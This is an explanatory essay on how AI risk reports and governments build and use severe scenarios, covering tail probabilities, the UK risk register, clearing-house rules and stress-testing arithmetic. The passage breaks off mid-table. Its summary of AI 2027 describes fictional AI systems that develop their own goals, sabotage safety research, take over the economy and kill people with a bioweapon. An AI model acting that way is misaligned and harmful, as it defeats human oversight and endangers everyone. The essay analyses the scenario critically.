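# Extreme but plausible scenarios in AI risk reports and government planning

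## What an extreme but plausible scenario is

An extreme but plausible scenario describes a severe outcome that its authors think could happen but do not expect. The phrase comes from financial regulation, where it describes the market conditions that a clearing house (a firm that guarantees trades between others) must be able to survive. Reports on AI risk often include something similar, a future in which outcomes are much worse or change is much faster than their authors expect. AI policy has no agreed definition of the term, and reports do not always attach a probability to these scenarios. Governments then have to decide whether to act on them and how much to spend.

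A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability, and it can be checked against events. For example, if a forecaster repeatedly gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70% of those days. A scenario describes one way events could go without claiming that they will, and its author may think it quite unlikely. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) writes a severe scenario for each health hazard it assesses, and describes these scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". An author can therefore publish an alarming scenario even if their central forecast, the outcome they treat as the middle or most likely one, is fairly mild.

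### The middle, the average and the tail

A numerical example shows how far a severe scenario can lie from a central forecast. Suppose a hazard causes some financial loss every year. Nobody knows next year's loss, but analysts have agreed on how likely each size of loss is. The full set of possible losses, with the chance of each, is called a probability distribution.

Suppose the median loss next year is £1bn, so the loss is as likely to be above £1bn as below it. Suppose also that the loss is lognormally distributed, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A loss of at least ten times the median is then as likely as a loss of at most a tenth of it. The log standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 2. In about two years out of three, the loss will therefore fall within a factor of e², or roughly 7.4, of the median, between £135m and £7.4bn.

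The mode is the most likely value, the peak of the curve. It equals the median multiplied by e⁻⁴, or about £18m. The mean is the average over a very long run of years, and it equals the median multiplied by e², or £7.4bn. The mean is much larger than the median because losses in this example cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few years of enormous losses can raise the average by more than any year can lower it.

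The median is the 50th percentile. The 95th percentile is the loss that 95% of years stay below, which here is £27bn, and the 99th percentile is £105bn. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where outcomes are severe and each one is unlikely.

| Planning point | Loss in the year | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | £18m | 98% |
| Median | £1bn | 50% |
| Mean | £7.4bn | 16% |
| 95th percentile | £27bn | 5% |
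| 99th percentile | £105bn | 1% |
| 99.5th percentile | £173bn | 0.5% |

Suppose a finance ministry wants to set money aside for the coming year. If it reserves the median, it runs short in half of all years. If it reserves the mean, it runs short in about one year in six. If it reserves £105bn, it runs short once in a hundred years, but in most years nearly all of the money sits idle. The largest budget is more than a hundred times the smallest, though all three rest on the same agreed facts about the hazard. The ministry's choice depends on what it needs the money to do. A body that can borrow through bad years and pay the debt down in good ones can plan around the mean, since that is its long-run cost, but one that must not fail even once has to consider the tail.

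Some of these differences are easy to miss in ordinary language. Statisticians use "expected loss" for the mean, but most people take it to mean the loss they should expect to see. In this example the mean is about 400 times the most likely loss. "Central forecast" is also ambiguous, because some forecasters report a median and others a mode.

The tail also matters to people planning for the average loss. In this distribution, the worst 1% of years account for about 37% of the mean. A decade has about a 90% chance of containing none of those years, so an official who estimates the average loss from ten years of records will usually underestimate it.

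Two experts could agree on the median loss and still differ tenfold on the 1-in-100 loss. With the median held at £1bn, lowering the log standard deviation from 2 to 1.5 reduces the 99th percentile to £33bn, while raising it to 2.5 increases the 99th percentile to £336bn.

### Why the exact story almost never happens

A scenario is usually a detailed story, and each added detail either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. For example, a scenario might have six steps, in which criminals obtain a capable AI model, use it to break into a water company, choose a certain city, and so on. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 64, or less than 2%. If the author adds that the attack comes in March and lasts nine days, the probability falls close to zero.

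Yet almost no reader cares whether the outage lasts nine days or eleven. It is a mistake to dismiss the scenario because its exact story is so improbable, since many other stories end in a disaster of the same size. The useful number is the exceedance probability, which is the chance, over a stated period, of an outcome at least as severe as the one described. In the lognormal example, the chance of a loss of £105bn or more is 1 in 100, while the chance of a loss within half a billion pounds of £105bn is only about 1 in 8,000.

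For its risk assessments, the UK's Cabinet Office (2024), the department at the centre of government, asks for generic scenarios that represent a whole type of risk. One reason it gives for leaving out a proposed risk is that the description is so specific that officials cannot complete parts of the assessment. This guidance is in an internal method document that the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry has made public.

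An exceedance probability, unlike a story, needs a stated period. If a loss has a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any one year, and the years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one such loss is about 2.5% over five years and 22% over fifty. A "1-in-200-year" event can happen next year and again the year after.

The other is a way to decide which scenarios count as "at least as bad". Unlike sums of money, scenarios that mix deaths, blackouts and damage to democratic institutions have no natural ranking. British officials score each scenario on seven dimensions of harm and combine the scores, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. A different way of combining them would put different events in the "at least as bad" group and so change the probability. A 5% chance of "something this severe" is therefore incomplete until the reader knows what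 severity means.

### Three official formulas

Regulators and governments have written the idea of a severe but believable case into rules several times, with quite different treatments of likelihood.

The best-known use of the phrase "extreme but plausible" is in the CPSS-IOSCO *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), a set of international standards from a committee of central banks and an association of securities regulators. The standards require a clearing house to hold enough money to cover a wide range of stress scenarios, including the failure of the one or two members whose collapse would cost it most "in extreme but plausible market conditions". They give no probability for such conditions, which they treat as changing with markets. The omission looks deliberate, because the document does give a number for the collateral that members post in advance, which must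 cover at least 99% of the estimated distribution of future exposure.

CPMI-IOSCO's *Resilience of central counterparties (CCPs)* (2017), guidance issued five years later by the same two bodies after one had changed its name, also leaves the phrase undefined. It does so expressly, and accepts that judgements of plausibility are often subjective. But it does set a minimum, which is that a clearing house should include all of the most extreme episodes on record, except any that a rigorous analysis shows could not recur. The passage of time alone is no reason to drop an episode. The clearing house must also add imagined events that have no precedent. For these, the guidance warns against simply combining the worst moves in every market, since the combination may not be plausible. A field with no past disasters on the relevant scale has no such minimum and has to rely on judgement throughout.

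In the financial use of the phrase, CPMI-IOSCO assumes that a large member has already failed when it describes the market conditions. "Plausible" therefore means plausible given that failure, which is a weaker claim than plausible given how things stand today.

The UK government's term for an extreme but plausible scenario is the "reasonable worst-case scenario". Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), defines the reasonable worst case as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Older editions had slightly milder wording. The *National risk register of civil emergencies* used the phrase "a challenging manifestation" of the scenario, after officials had excluded highly implausible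 ones.

Neither wording contains a number, but British officials estimate a probability separately. After writing the scenario, they estimate the chance that it will occur at least once in the next five years, or two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. They place the result in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The chance of a detailed scenario occurring exactly as written is close to zero, so the bands make sense only as rough exceedance probabilities, meaning the chance of an event at least as severe as the scenario.

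There is also a floor for entry. According to the Cabinet Office document, a risk generally needs at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. A malicious risk can qualify without meeting that figure if credible evidence shows that attackers have the intent and the capability and that the country is vulnerable. (In one place the document renders 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%. The correct figure is 0.001%, and the slip is a fair warning about how badly people handle numbers of this size.)

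"Reasonable worst case" therefore does not correspond to any particular probability. The 2026 guide puts its pandemic scenario, in which up to half of the population falls ill, in the 5–25% band over five years, which works out at 1–5.6% a year. Other entries in the same register carry the same label but have a five-year chance below 0.2%. A reader who knows only the label could be wrong about the likelihood by a factor of a hundred or more.

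Officials also have some freedom in choosing how severe to make the case, and the score depends on that choice. The more severe the scenario, the lower the chance of anything at least as bad. British scientists raised this point shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic in *National Security Risk Assessment 2019* (Vallance, 2019), a letter from the government's chief scientific adviser giving the Cabinet Office the views of departments' science advisers on the method. Hammond (2019) replied for the Cabinet Office six days later in *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, agreeing that the definition of the reasonable worst case, and its effect on the likelihood and impact scores, should be a priority.

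European insurance law instead starts from the probability. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II, sets the capital that an insurer must hold. Article 101, which the European insurance regulator EIOPA reproduces in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, fixes that capital at the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's own funds, with 99.5% confidence over one year. Value-at-Risk is a percentile, and at this level the insurer should lose more than that amount only once in 200 years on average, according to Boonen's *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for Life Insurance Companies based on Expected Shortfall*.

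The insurance rule sets the size of the loss but not its cause, so any mixture of storms, lawsuits and falling share prices counts if it adds up to that amount. In the lognormal example the rule gives a single figure, £173bn, whereas "extreme but plausible" gives no figure until somebody exercises judgement. The British floor of 1 in 100,000 would by itself allow scenarios of up to about £5 trillion, more than the UK produces in a year, which suggests that the lognormal curve stops being believable at some smaller loss.

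A standard this precise has its own drawbacks. A percentile marks where the tail begins, but not how large the losses beyond that point are. In the example, losses average about £417bn in the years when they exceed £173bn. The threshold is also hard to estimate. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, points out that 200 years ago Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars, and that the car, modern health care and digital finance have all arrived since. No insurer has 200 years of relevant data, so the 99.5% figure comes from a model. This is a strong objection to how well insurers can estimate the loss, but the standard itself is still clear. Everyone can see what level of safety the law requires and can argue about whether a given insurer has reached it.

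### Four uses of an extreme scenario

How much a missing probability matters depends on what the reader wants the scenario for.

A scenario can serve as a warning by showing people a danger they had not considered and explaining how it could come about. The mechanism has to be sound and the harm serious, but the warning can be useful before anyone has estimated how likely the scenario is.

An extreme but plausible scenario can also test a plan. A stress test checks whether an institution or plan would survive a specified severe scenario. The result depends on the plan and the severity of the scenario, not on how likely it is. If a hospital's generators run for two days, its plan fails in a four-day blackout, whether such a blackout happens once in twenty years or once in a thousand. Some tests deliberately go beyond plausible scenarios. A reverse stress test, for example, starts from a failure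 and works back to the conditions that would cause it. CPSS-IOSCO recommends reverse stress tests to clearing houses as a management tool, but adds that the results need not determine how much money they hold.

Some stress tests have no pass mark. CPMI-IOSCO's *Framework for supervisory stress testing of central counterparties (CCPs)* (2018) distinguishes the tests that each clearing house runs on itself, which it can pass or fail, from exercises in which supervisors apply one shock to many clearing houses at once to learn where losses would build up.

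Rehearsals are different again, because people use them to practise. Clearing houses hold joint "fire drills" for the default of a member, and after the Covid-19 pandemic the UK government designed a National Exercising Programme for emergencies. A good exercise needs specific details, such as a time of day, a named substation and a minister who cannot be reached. These details give the participants something to do, even though they make the scenario almost certain never to happen as written. Much of what participants learn will carry over to other emergencies, and British planners count on this when they prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of power or water.

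Likelihood still matters indirectly. Staff time is limited, so an organisation that can run two exercises a year will sensibly favour more likely emergencies. But an emergency's likelihood does not affect the result of a test, or the value of a drill once it is under way.

Someone deciding how much money to hold in reserve, or how many doses to stockpile, has to either know how often a given amount would fall short or adopt a coverage standard chosen in advance. The standard may be a probability, as in insurance, or a simple rule, such as the requirement that a clearing house withstand the default of the one or two members to which it is most exposed.

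Suppose a ministry receives a well-argued report that describes a £105bn loss but gives no probability. The ministry can publish a warning, check its plans against the scenario and run an exercise the same month. But it cannot tell how much protection a £105bn reserve would give. If annual losses follow a lognormal distribution with a median of £1bn and a log standard deviation of 2, a loss at least that large occurs once in a hundred years. With a log standard deviation of 1.5, it occurs about once in a thousand years, and with 2.5, about once in thirty years.

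## How AI reports construct their extreme cases

AI reports construct severe scenarios in different ways. Some tell a causal story, while others combine a list of uncertain factors or present an imagined crisis to a group of experts. Economists can run a model with extreme inputs. Researchers on bank stress testing also search for the worst loss within a range of conditions already judged plausible. The method determines which parts of a scenario the writers simply chose and which followed from something they had measured, so it matters to anyone asking how likely the scenario is.

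### A causal story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, is the best-known AI scenario written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems keep improving at AI research. In early 2027 they come close to automating all coding, and China steals one of them. Over the rest of that year the systems improve themselves until they far outperform the best humans at every cognitive task, and they acquire goals of their own. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

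The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, AI systems gradually take over running the economy, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, changes how it builds its systems, and ends up with AI that does what people want.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland explained how the authors chose this path. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the large questions, such as when AI would automate human work and how far governments would get involved, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details that each looked unlikely. For example, it is very hard to predict what goals an advanced AI system would have, so they listed several hypotheses and used their favourite in the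 story. Lifland recalled giving it a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.

Lifland also noted that a story built by always choosing the likeliest event will have too few surprises. If something startling has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the likelier option every month will never include a startling event, yet there is a 67% chance of at least one over three years. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably still had too few surprises, although each one added would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

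A story set at the most likely date, or mode, can describe events that its authors expect to come later. Kokotajlo and Lifland state in the scenario's first footnote that it shows "something like our mode", and that their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) was somewhat later. Forecasts of arrival dates often have this shape, because an event cannot arrive in the past but may be decades away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster's median is five years from now and the waiting time is lognormally distributed with a log standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely moment is then 2.6 years away, but the forecaster gives a 21% chance that the event will have happened by then.

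*AI 2027* is an odd example of an extreme scenario because its authors placed its path near the centre of their own forecast. One of its two endings is about as severe as an ending can be, and they thought it the more likely one. A reader who expects much slower progress would place the same story far out in the tail of their forecast.

Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote a second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer of disaster than they were. They also tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but found none that seemed realistic to them. This is stronger evidence about their assumptions than about the world, because they may have missed a realistic path.

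The numerical forecasts that accompany the scenario shaped it in different ways. The authors forecast the growth of computing power early and used the results directly in the story. They finished the forecasts of dates and of the speed of progress later, when moving events by a year would have meant rewriting much of the text. According to Lifland, those later forecasts mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

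*AI 2027* shows where its scenario falls within its forecast of dates and gives rough odds for some of the scenario's details. These figures do not give a probability for the whole scenario or for an outcome at least as severe.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a report describes a catastrophe in five steps, and each step has a 30% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24% (1 in 400), even though each step is plausible.

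| Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% |
| 40% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If one expert assigns 30% to each step and another assigns 40%, their results for the whole chain will differ fourfold. Few people can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance when judging an event with no precedent, so the result should carry a wide margin of error.

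Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the probability of the whole scenario only if each is the probability of that step given the earlier ones. In *AI 2027*, the theft of OpenBrain's model intensifies the race between the United States and China. Suppose a theft and an all-out race each have a 30% chance overall, but a theft would raise the chance of a race to 80%. The chance of both is 24%, whereas multiplying the two overall figures would give 9%.

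A critic can also include steps that the harm does not need, such as the biological weapon in *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that once everybody defers to AI systems with the wrong goals, human defeat is overdetermined, and the weapon is only the mechanism the authors happened to pick. If he is right, an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe of this size should leave out the last step. In the five-step example, that raises the figure from 0.24% to 0.81%.

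Other scenarios may lead to the same outcome. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 0.24% chance each would add up to 4.8%, so a budget official needs estimates for the other scenarios too.

### Checking the story against events

A detailed story with dates has the advantage that people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Forecasters using this method write a concrete path, later measure how fast events are moving along it, and adjust the forecast.

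| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18bn | about $20bn (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland estimated that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, depending on the type of average, and treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland thought the second method gave too much weight to computing power, which is the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions.

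Even a single measure can be hard to grade, because the result depends on the baseline. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before a system's success rate falls below 80%. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published. The two figures differ because the published curve contained an error.

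If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

This is more accountability than most scenario writers offer, though the authors graded their own work. The grade also covers the least dramatic part of the story. A pace of 65% doesn't mean the rest has a 65% chance of happening, and benchmark scores and revenues from 2025 give little evidence about whether later systems would develop their own goals and hide them.

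### Combining uncertain factors

Authors who do not want to commit to one path can list the main uncertainties and combine them, a method foresight specialists call morphological analysis. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used it for *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios completed in 2025.

The team began with 25 factors that could affect high-stakes decisions about AI. It kept nine, chosen to be as independent of each other as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. One question is whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths or $100bn of damage, or shifts an election result by more than 3%. A third is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union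 and China, have agreed binding limits on developing the most powerful models.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team then went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI cannot automate AI research, because it thought governments would not treat such AI as a security priority. The team describes four such exclusions. If each removes every matching combination, 210 of the 512 remain.

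The team then had to narrow the remaining combinations to about ten, the number it thought readers could handle. It grouped them by storyline, decided which groups policymakers most needed to see, and revised the drafts with advice from 20 outside experts. The first drafts assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the experts commented, the team added an ending in which the rivalry continues for years without war.

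The final set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. Severe outcomes can occur even when progress is slow. In Plateau, AI developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. One ending is fairly pleasant, with cheap and useful AI that gives people time to adapt. In the other, a late breakthrough leads a company to release a capable model that anyone can download. Outsiders strip out its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

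Readers should not treat these endings as equally likely, because the team chose them partly for their relevance to policy. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that these are not unlikely but that misuse matters more for policy. This is a sensible way to choose material for planning, but it means the set contains more trouble than the team's own beliefs would imply. If six of ten endings were bad, a reader could not infer a 60% chance of a bad outcome.

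The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously and examine the decisions that lead to it. Yet one of its key takeaways, "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", is a claim about probability. The team argues in support that even today's AI would change work and culture if widely adopted. That may be right, but the argument does not come from the procedure of combining and discarding.

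The nine definitions are more useful here than the finished stories. Because they have thresholds, forecasters could estimate a probability for each factor and for some pairs of factors. Estimates for single factors would not be enough, because the team's exclusions assume that some factors depend on others, and a storyline's probability depends on how strong those dependencies are. If all nine factors were independent and had even odds, each combination would have a 1 in 512 chance, or about 0.2%, and a storyline covering 20 combinations would have a chance of about 4%.

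According to the Centre, the Government Office for Science used the same approach for the UK government's AI scenarios for 2030. Reports can depend on one another whatever methods they use. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, and the Centre took its usual upper limits on computing power from *AI 2027*. If the Centre's report and *AI 2027* both describe an arms race or a loss of control, their agreement therefore counts as somewhat less than two separate opinions.

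### Crisis games

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports on 26 crisis games that the American research institute ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In RAND's "Day After" method, the organisers write a plausible crisis in advance, and the players start after it has begun, reason through its implications and decide how to respond. These games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and the other about business and civil society, both set in a world where AGI has arrived.

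A typical game lasted two hours and had ten to 16 players. They came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included former government employees, leaders of companies and civil-society groups, AI policy specialists and think-tank researchers. Note-takers filled in a standard template. RAND then used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and had the results reviewed for accuracy and completeness.

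In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They also saw that if output grows while employment falls, income tax brings in less money just as demand for public spending rises. Players worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, since adopting AI faster might worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly might mean losing ground abroad.

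Running 26 games instead of one showed that the warning about displaced workers did not depend on a particular set of players. But the same team wrote the crisis that every group had to deal with, so the games are not 26 independent pieces of evidence that such displacement will happen. The players' warnings concern what governments would struggle with if AGI arrived and disrupted the economy in roughly the way the scenario described.

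RAND gives no probability for either scenario in its summary of the games, and the method cannot produce one. Players could doubt the premise, but they were asked to accept it and carry on. A game can expose a power the government lacks, an unclear chain of command or a decision that nobody has prepared for. Most of RAND's recommendations address gaps like these. They include real-time monitoring of the labour market, emergency spending powers that lawmakers approve in advance and that take effect when job losses cross a threshold, and playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms.

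The threshold is useful to a government that cannot agree on how likely the crisis is. Officials can write the rule now and spend most of the money only if the job losses appear. They would still have to decide how large the emergency programme should be, and a two-hour discussion of one imagined crisis is a weak basis for that decision.

### An economic model with extreme inputs

A model makes the link between assumptions and results explicit. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how different levels of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026.

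The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Either a worker or some form of capital, meaning machines and software, performs each instance of a task. Before AI, workers receive 60% of national income and the owners of capital receive the other 40%. AI then changes the economy through three quantities:

- *m*, the share of all tasks that AI affects, weighted by the wages paid for them;
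- *d*, the share of instances of those tasks in which people actually use AI;
- *a*, the gain each time they use it, in logarithms, so that 0.45 means about 57% more output for the same cost.

For small changes, the percentage gain in total factor productivity (the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) is approximately 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*. The formula includes 0.6 because AI acts on work people do, which accounts for 60% of income. In the middle scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than productivity because AI also draws in investment.

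Whether AI helps a worker or replaces one determines who gets the money, but it does not affect the formula. When AI takes over a task completely, everything employers used to pay workers for it goes to capital, even if the cost saving is small. New tasks for people can return some of that income to workers. Displaced workers have to look for jobs outside the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62% of American workers. The harder that switch is, the higher unemployment rises.

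| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logs (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation (0.17 is normal) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
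| *Results for 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The extreme scenario's values for the first three inputs are 2.5, 3 and about 2.7 times those in the modest scenario. The model multiplies these inputs, so their product is 20 times as large. The effect on GDP is also about 20 times as large. An input that looks only moderately optimistic or pessimistic on its own can therefore contribute to a result with no historical precedent. For comparison, the fastest American growth in the dot-com boom was 4.7%, in 1999.

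Korinek and colleagues have some evidence for most of their inputs. The 50% figure for affected tasks is near the top of an earlier study's ratings of what AI could feasibly do, and the 90% replacement rate corresponds to people routinely handing whole jobs to AI agents. They chose the 2030 values, which they call scenario assumptions, and did not estimate how likely all of them are to occur together.

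In the extreme scenario, workers as a group have almost the same income as they would have had without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while the economy grows by about a third (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The combined pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and the combined pay of all other workers rises by nearly the same amount of money.

Some of the most striking numbers depend on assumptions that are the same in all three scenarios, such as how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the main version of the extreme scenario, cognitive unemployment is 17.9% and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. If wages adjust freely, unemployment is only 2.6%, but wages are 42% lower. If they adjust very slowly, wages are slightly higher than without AI and unemployment reaches 24%. A finance ministry that planned for mass unemployment might therefore face a collapse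 in pay instead, which would require a different programme.

The other assumption is how readily investors supply more capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2% lower than it would be without AI if capital is scarce, and 30% higher if capital is unlimited. Whether AI raises or lowers pay therefore depends on an assumption unrelated to how capable AI becomes.

The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, political responses, business cycles and financial crises. Unemployed workers in the model do not cause a recession by spending less, although that could make the extreme case considerably worse. AI affects only cognitive tasks, so the model excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. Workers differ only in whether they have a job and which of the two groups they belong to, which makes it hard to see how losing a career harms individuals.

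The model also leaves out AI that speeds up AI research. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language companion to the paper, says the extreme scenario would likely require AI systems that improve themselves. AI's capabilities in 2030 are an input to the model, which calculates their economic effects but omits some important ways those effects could feed back into AI progress. AI raises the stock of new ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario, and Korinek and colleagues describe their estimates of this effect as a likely lower bound.

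According to Anthropic, some economists who read the draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment than as a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show. More than one economist thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. They write that none can be ruled out today, but that is true of many scenarios and does not help set a budget. They compare the extreme case with a literature on very fast growth that includes *AI 2027*, even though that story's own authors placed it near their most likely path. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose typical answers were close to the substantial scenario.

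"Extreme" in this paper refers to the size of the economic change, not to the worst result for any particular group. If capital is scarce in the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% higher than without AI, compared with 32% higher in the main version, and workers receive 41.2% of GDP. Their total income is then about a sixth lower than it would have been without AI, whereas in the main version it hardly changes. An official who cared about workers' incomes and planned for the scenario with the most growth would miss a worse case in the same model.

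### Searching for the worst loss

Bank stress testers can avoid that mistake by first deciding which combinations of conditions are plausible, then searching all of them for the one that does the most damage. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) sets out such a method.

The method requires a list of risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates, estimates of how much each one varies and how they move together, and a formula for the resulting loss. The analyst uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far any combination of factors lies from normal conditions. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlation, so when two factors that normally rise together do so, the combination is less extreme than if they were unrelated. Every combination within a chosen distance counts as plausible.

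For example, suppose the loss is *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are independent factors, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The analyst counts any scenario within three standard deviations of the average as plausible. Because the factors are independent, a scenario's distance from the average is √(*x*² + *y*²), so the plausible region is a circle with a radius of 3.

It may seem natural to set both factors to 3, since each is then at the limit of what is plausible. That gives a loss of 6. But the distance of this point from the centre is √(9 + 9) = 4.24, well outside the circle. The worst point inside lies on the edge, where the two factors are equal. There 2*x*² = 9, so *x* and *y* are both 2.12 and the loss is 4.24. (The number 4.24 appears twice because of the symmetry of the example. It is a distance in the first case and a loss in the second.)

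If the factors follow bell curves, the chance of a loss of at least 4.24 is about 1 in 740, and the chance of a loss of at least 6 is about 1 in 90,000. An analyst who pushed each factor to its own limit would think a loss of 6 was just about plausible, overestimating its probability by a factor of more than a hundred. International regulators warn clearing houses against the same mistake of combining the worst moves in every market.

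The chance of a combination falling anywhere outside the circle is about 1.1%. Most of those combinations do less damage than the worst point on the edge, and many produce gains. Saying that a stress test covers 99% of conditions therefore does not mean that losses will exceed the stress scenario 1% of the time.

Correlation can change the answer completely.

| Correlation between the factors | Worst loss within 3 standard deviations | Distance of the point where both equal 3 |
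|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 0.5 | 5.20 | 3.46 |
| 0.8 | 5.69 | 3.16 |

A future in which everything goes wrong at once is nearly plausible if the factors tend to rise together, but far-fetched if one tends to fall when another rises.

The same question applies to the extreme economic scenario, which moves six inputs at once towards larger or more disruptive change. Suppose, for illustration, that each input was two standard deviations from its central value. If the inputs were independent, the combination would be 4.9 standard deviations from the centre, which almost anybody would call implausible. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8, it would be only 2.2 away. Some positive correlation seems likely, since businesses would probably adopt more capable AI faster and hand over more whole tasks to it. But nobody has observed enough economies going through this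 change to measure the correlation.

A search for the worst case also helps identify the factors that cause it. If the loss in the two-factor example were 2*x* + *y* instead, the worst plausible point would be *x* = 2.68 and *y* = 1.34, with a loss of 6.71, so an institution that wants to reduce its risk should start with *x*. This is harder to learn from a single vivid story because its author has already decided which factor does the damage.

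This is the only method described here with a built-in measure of plausibility, and with an agreed probability distribution it can also provide an exceedance probability. But it needs measurements. Banks can use decades of daily prices to estimate how markets move, and even those records can miss a crisis unlike any before it. For AI, an analyst would have to use expert judgement about each factor and every pair of factors instead. With the nine questions that the Centre for Future Generations used, that would mean nine estimates of likelihood and 36 of how one answer affects another.

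## Why a budget needs a probability

A government that takes a severe scenario seriously will usually want to make it less likely, and it must decide how much to pay. The standard calculation estimates how much loss a measure prevents in an average year:

yearly benefit = *p* × *L* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability that the loss occurs in a given year, *L* is the size of the loss, and *r* is the share of that probability the measure removes.

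Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid would cost £100bn, and a programme costing £200m a year would cut its probability by a tenth. If the attack has a 2% chance of happening each year, the programme lowers that to 1.8%. The expected benefit is 0.02 × £100bn × 0.1 = £200m a year, which equals the programme's cost. The break-even probability, the lowest at which the programme is worth its cost, is therefore 2%.

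| Annual probability of the attack | Yearly benefit | Benefit per £1 spent |
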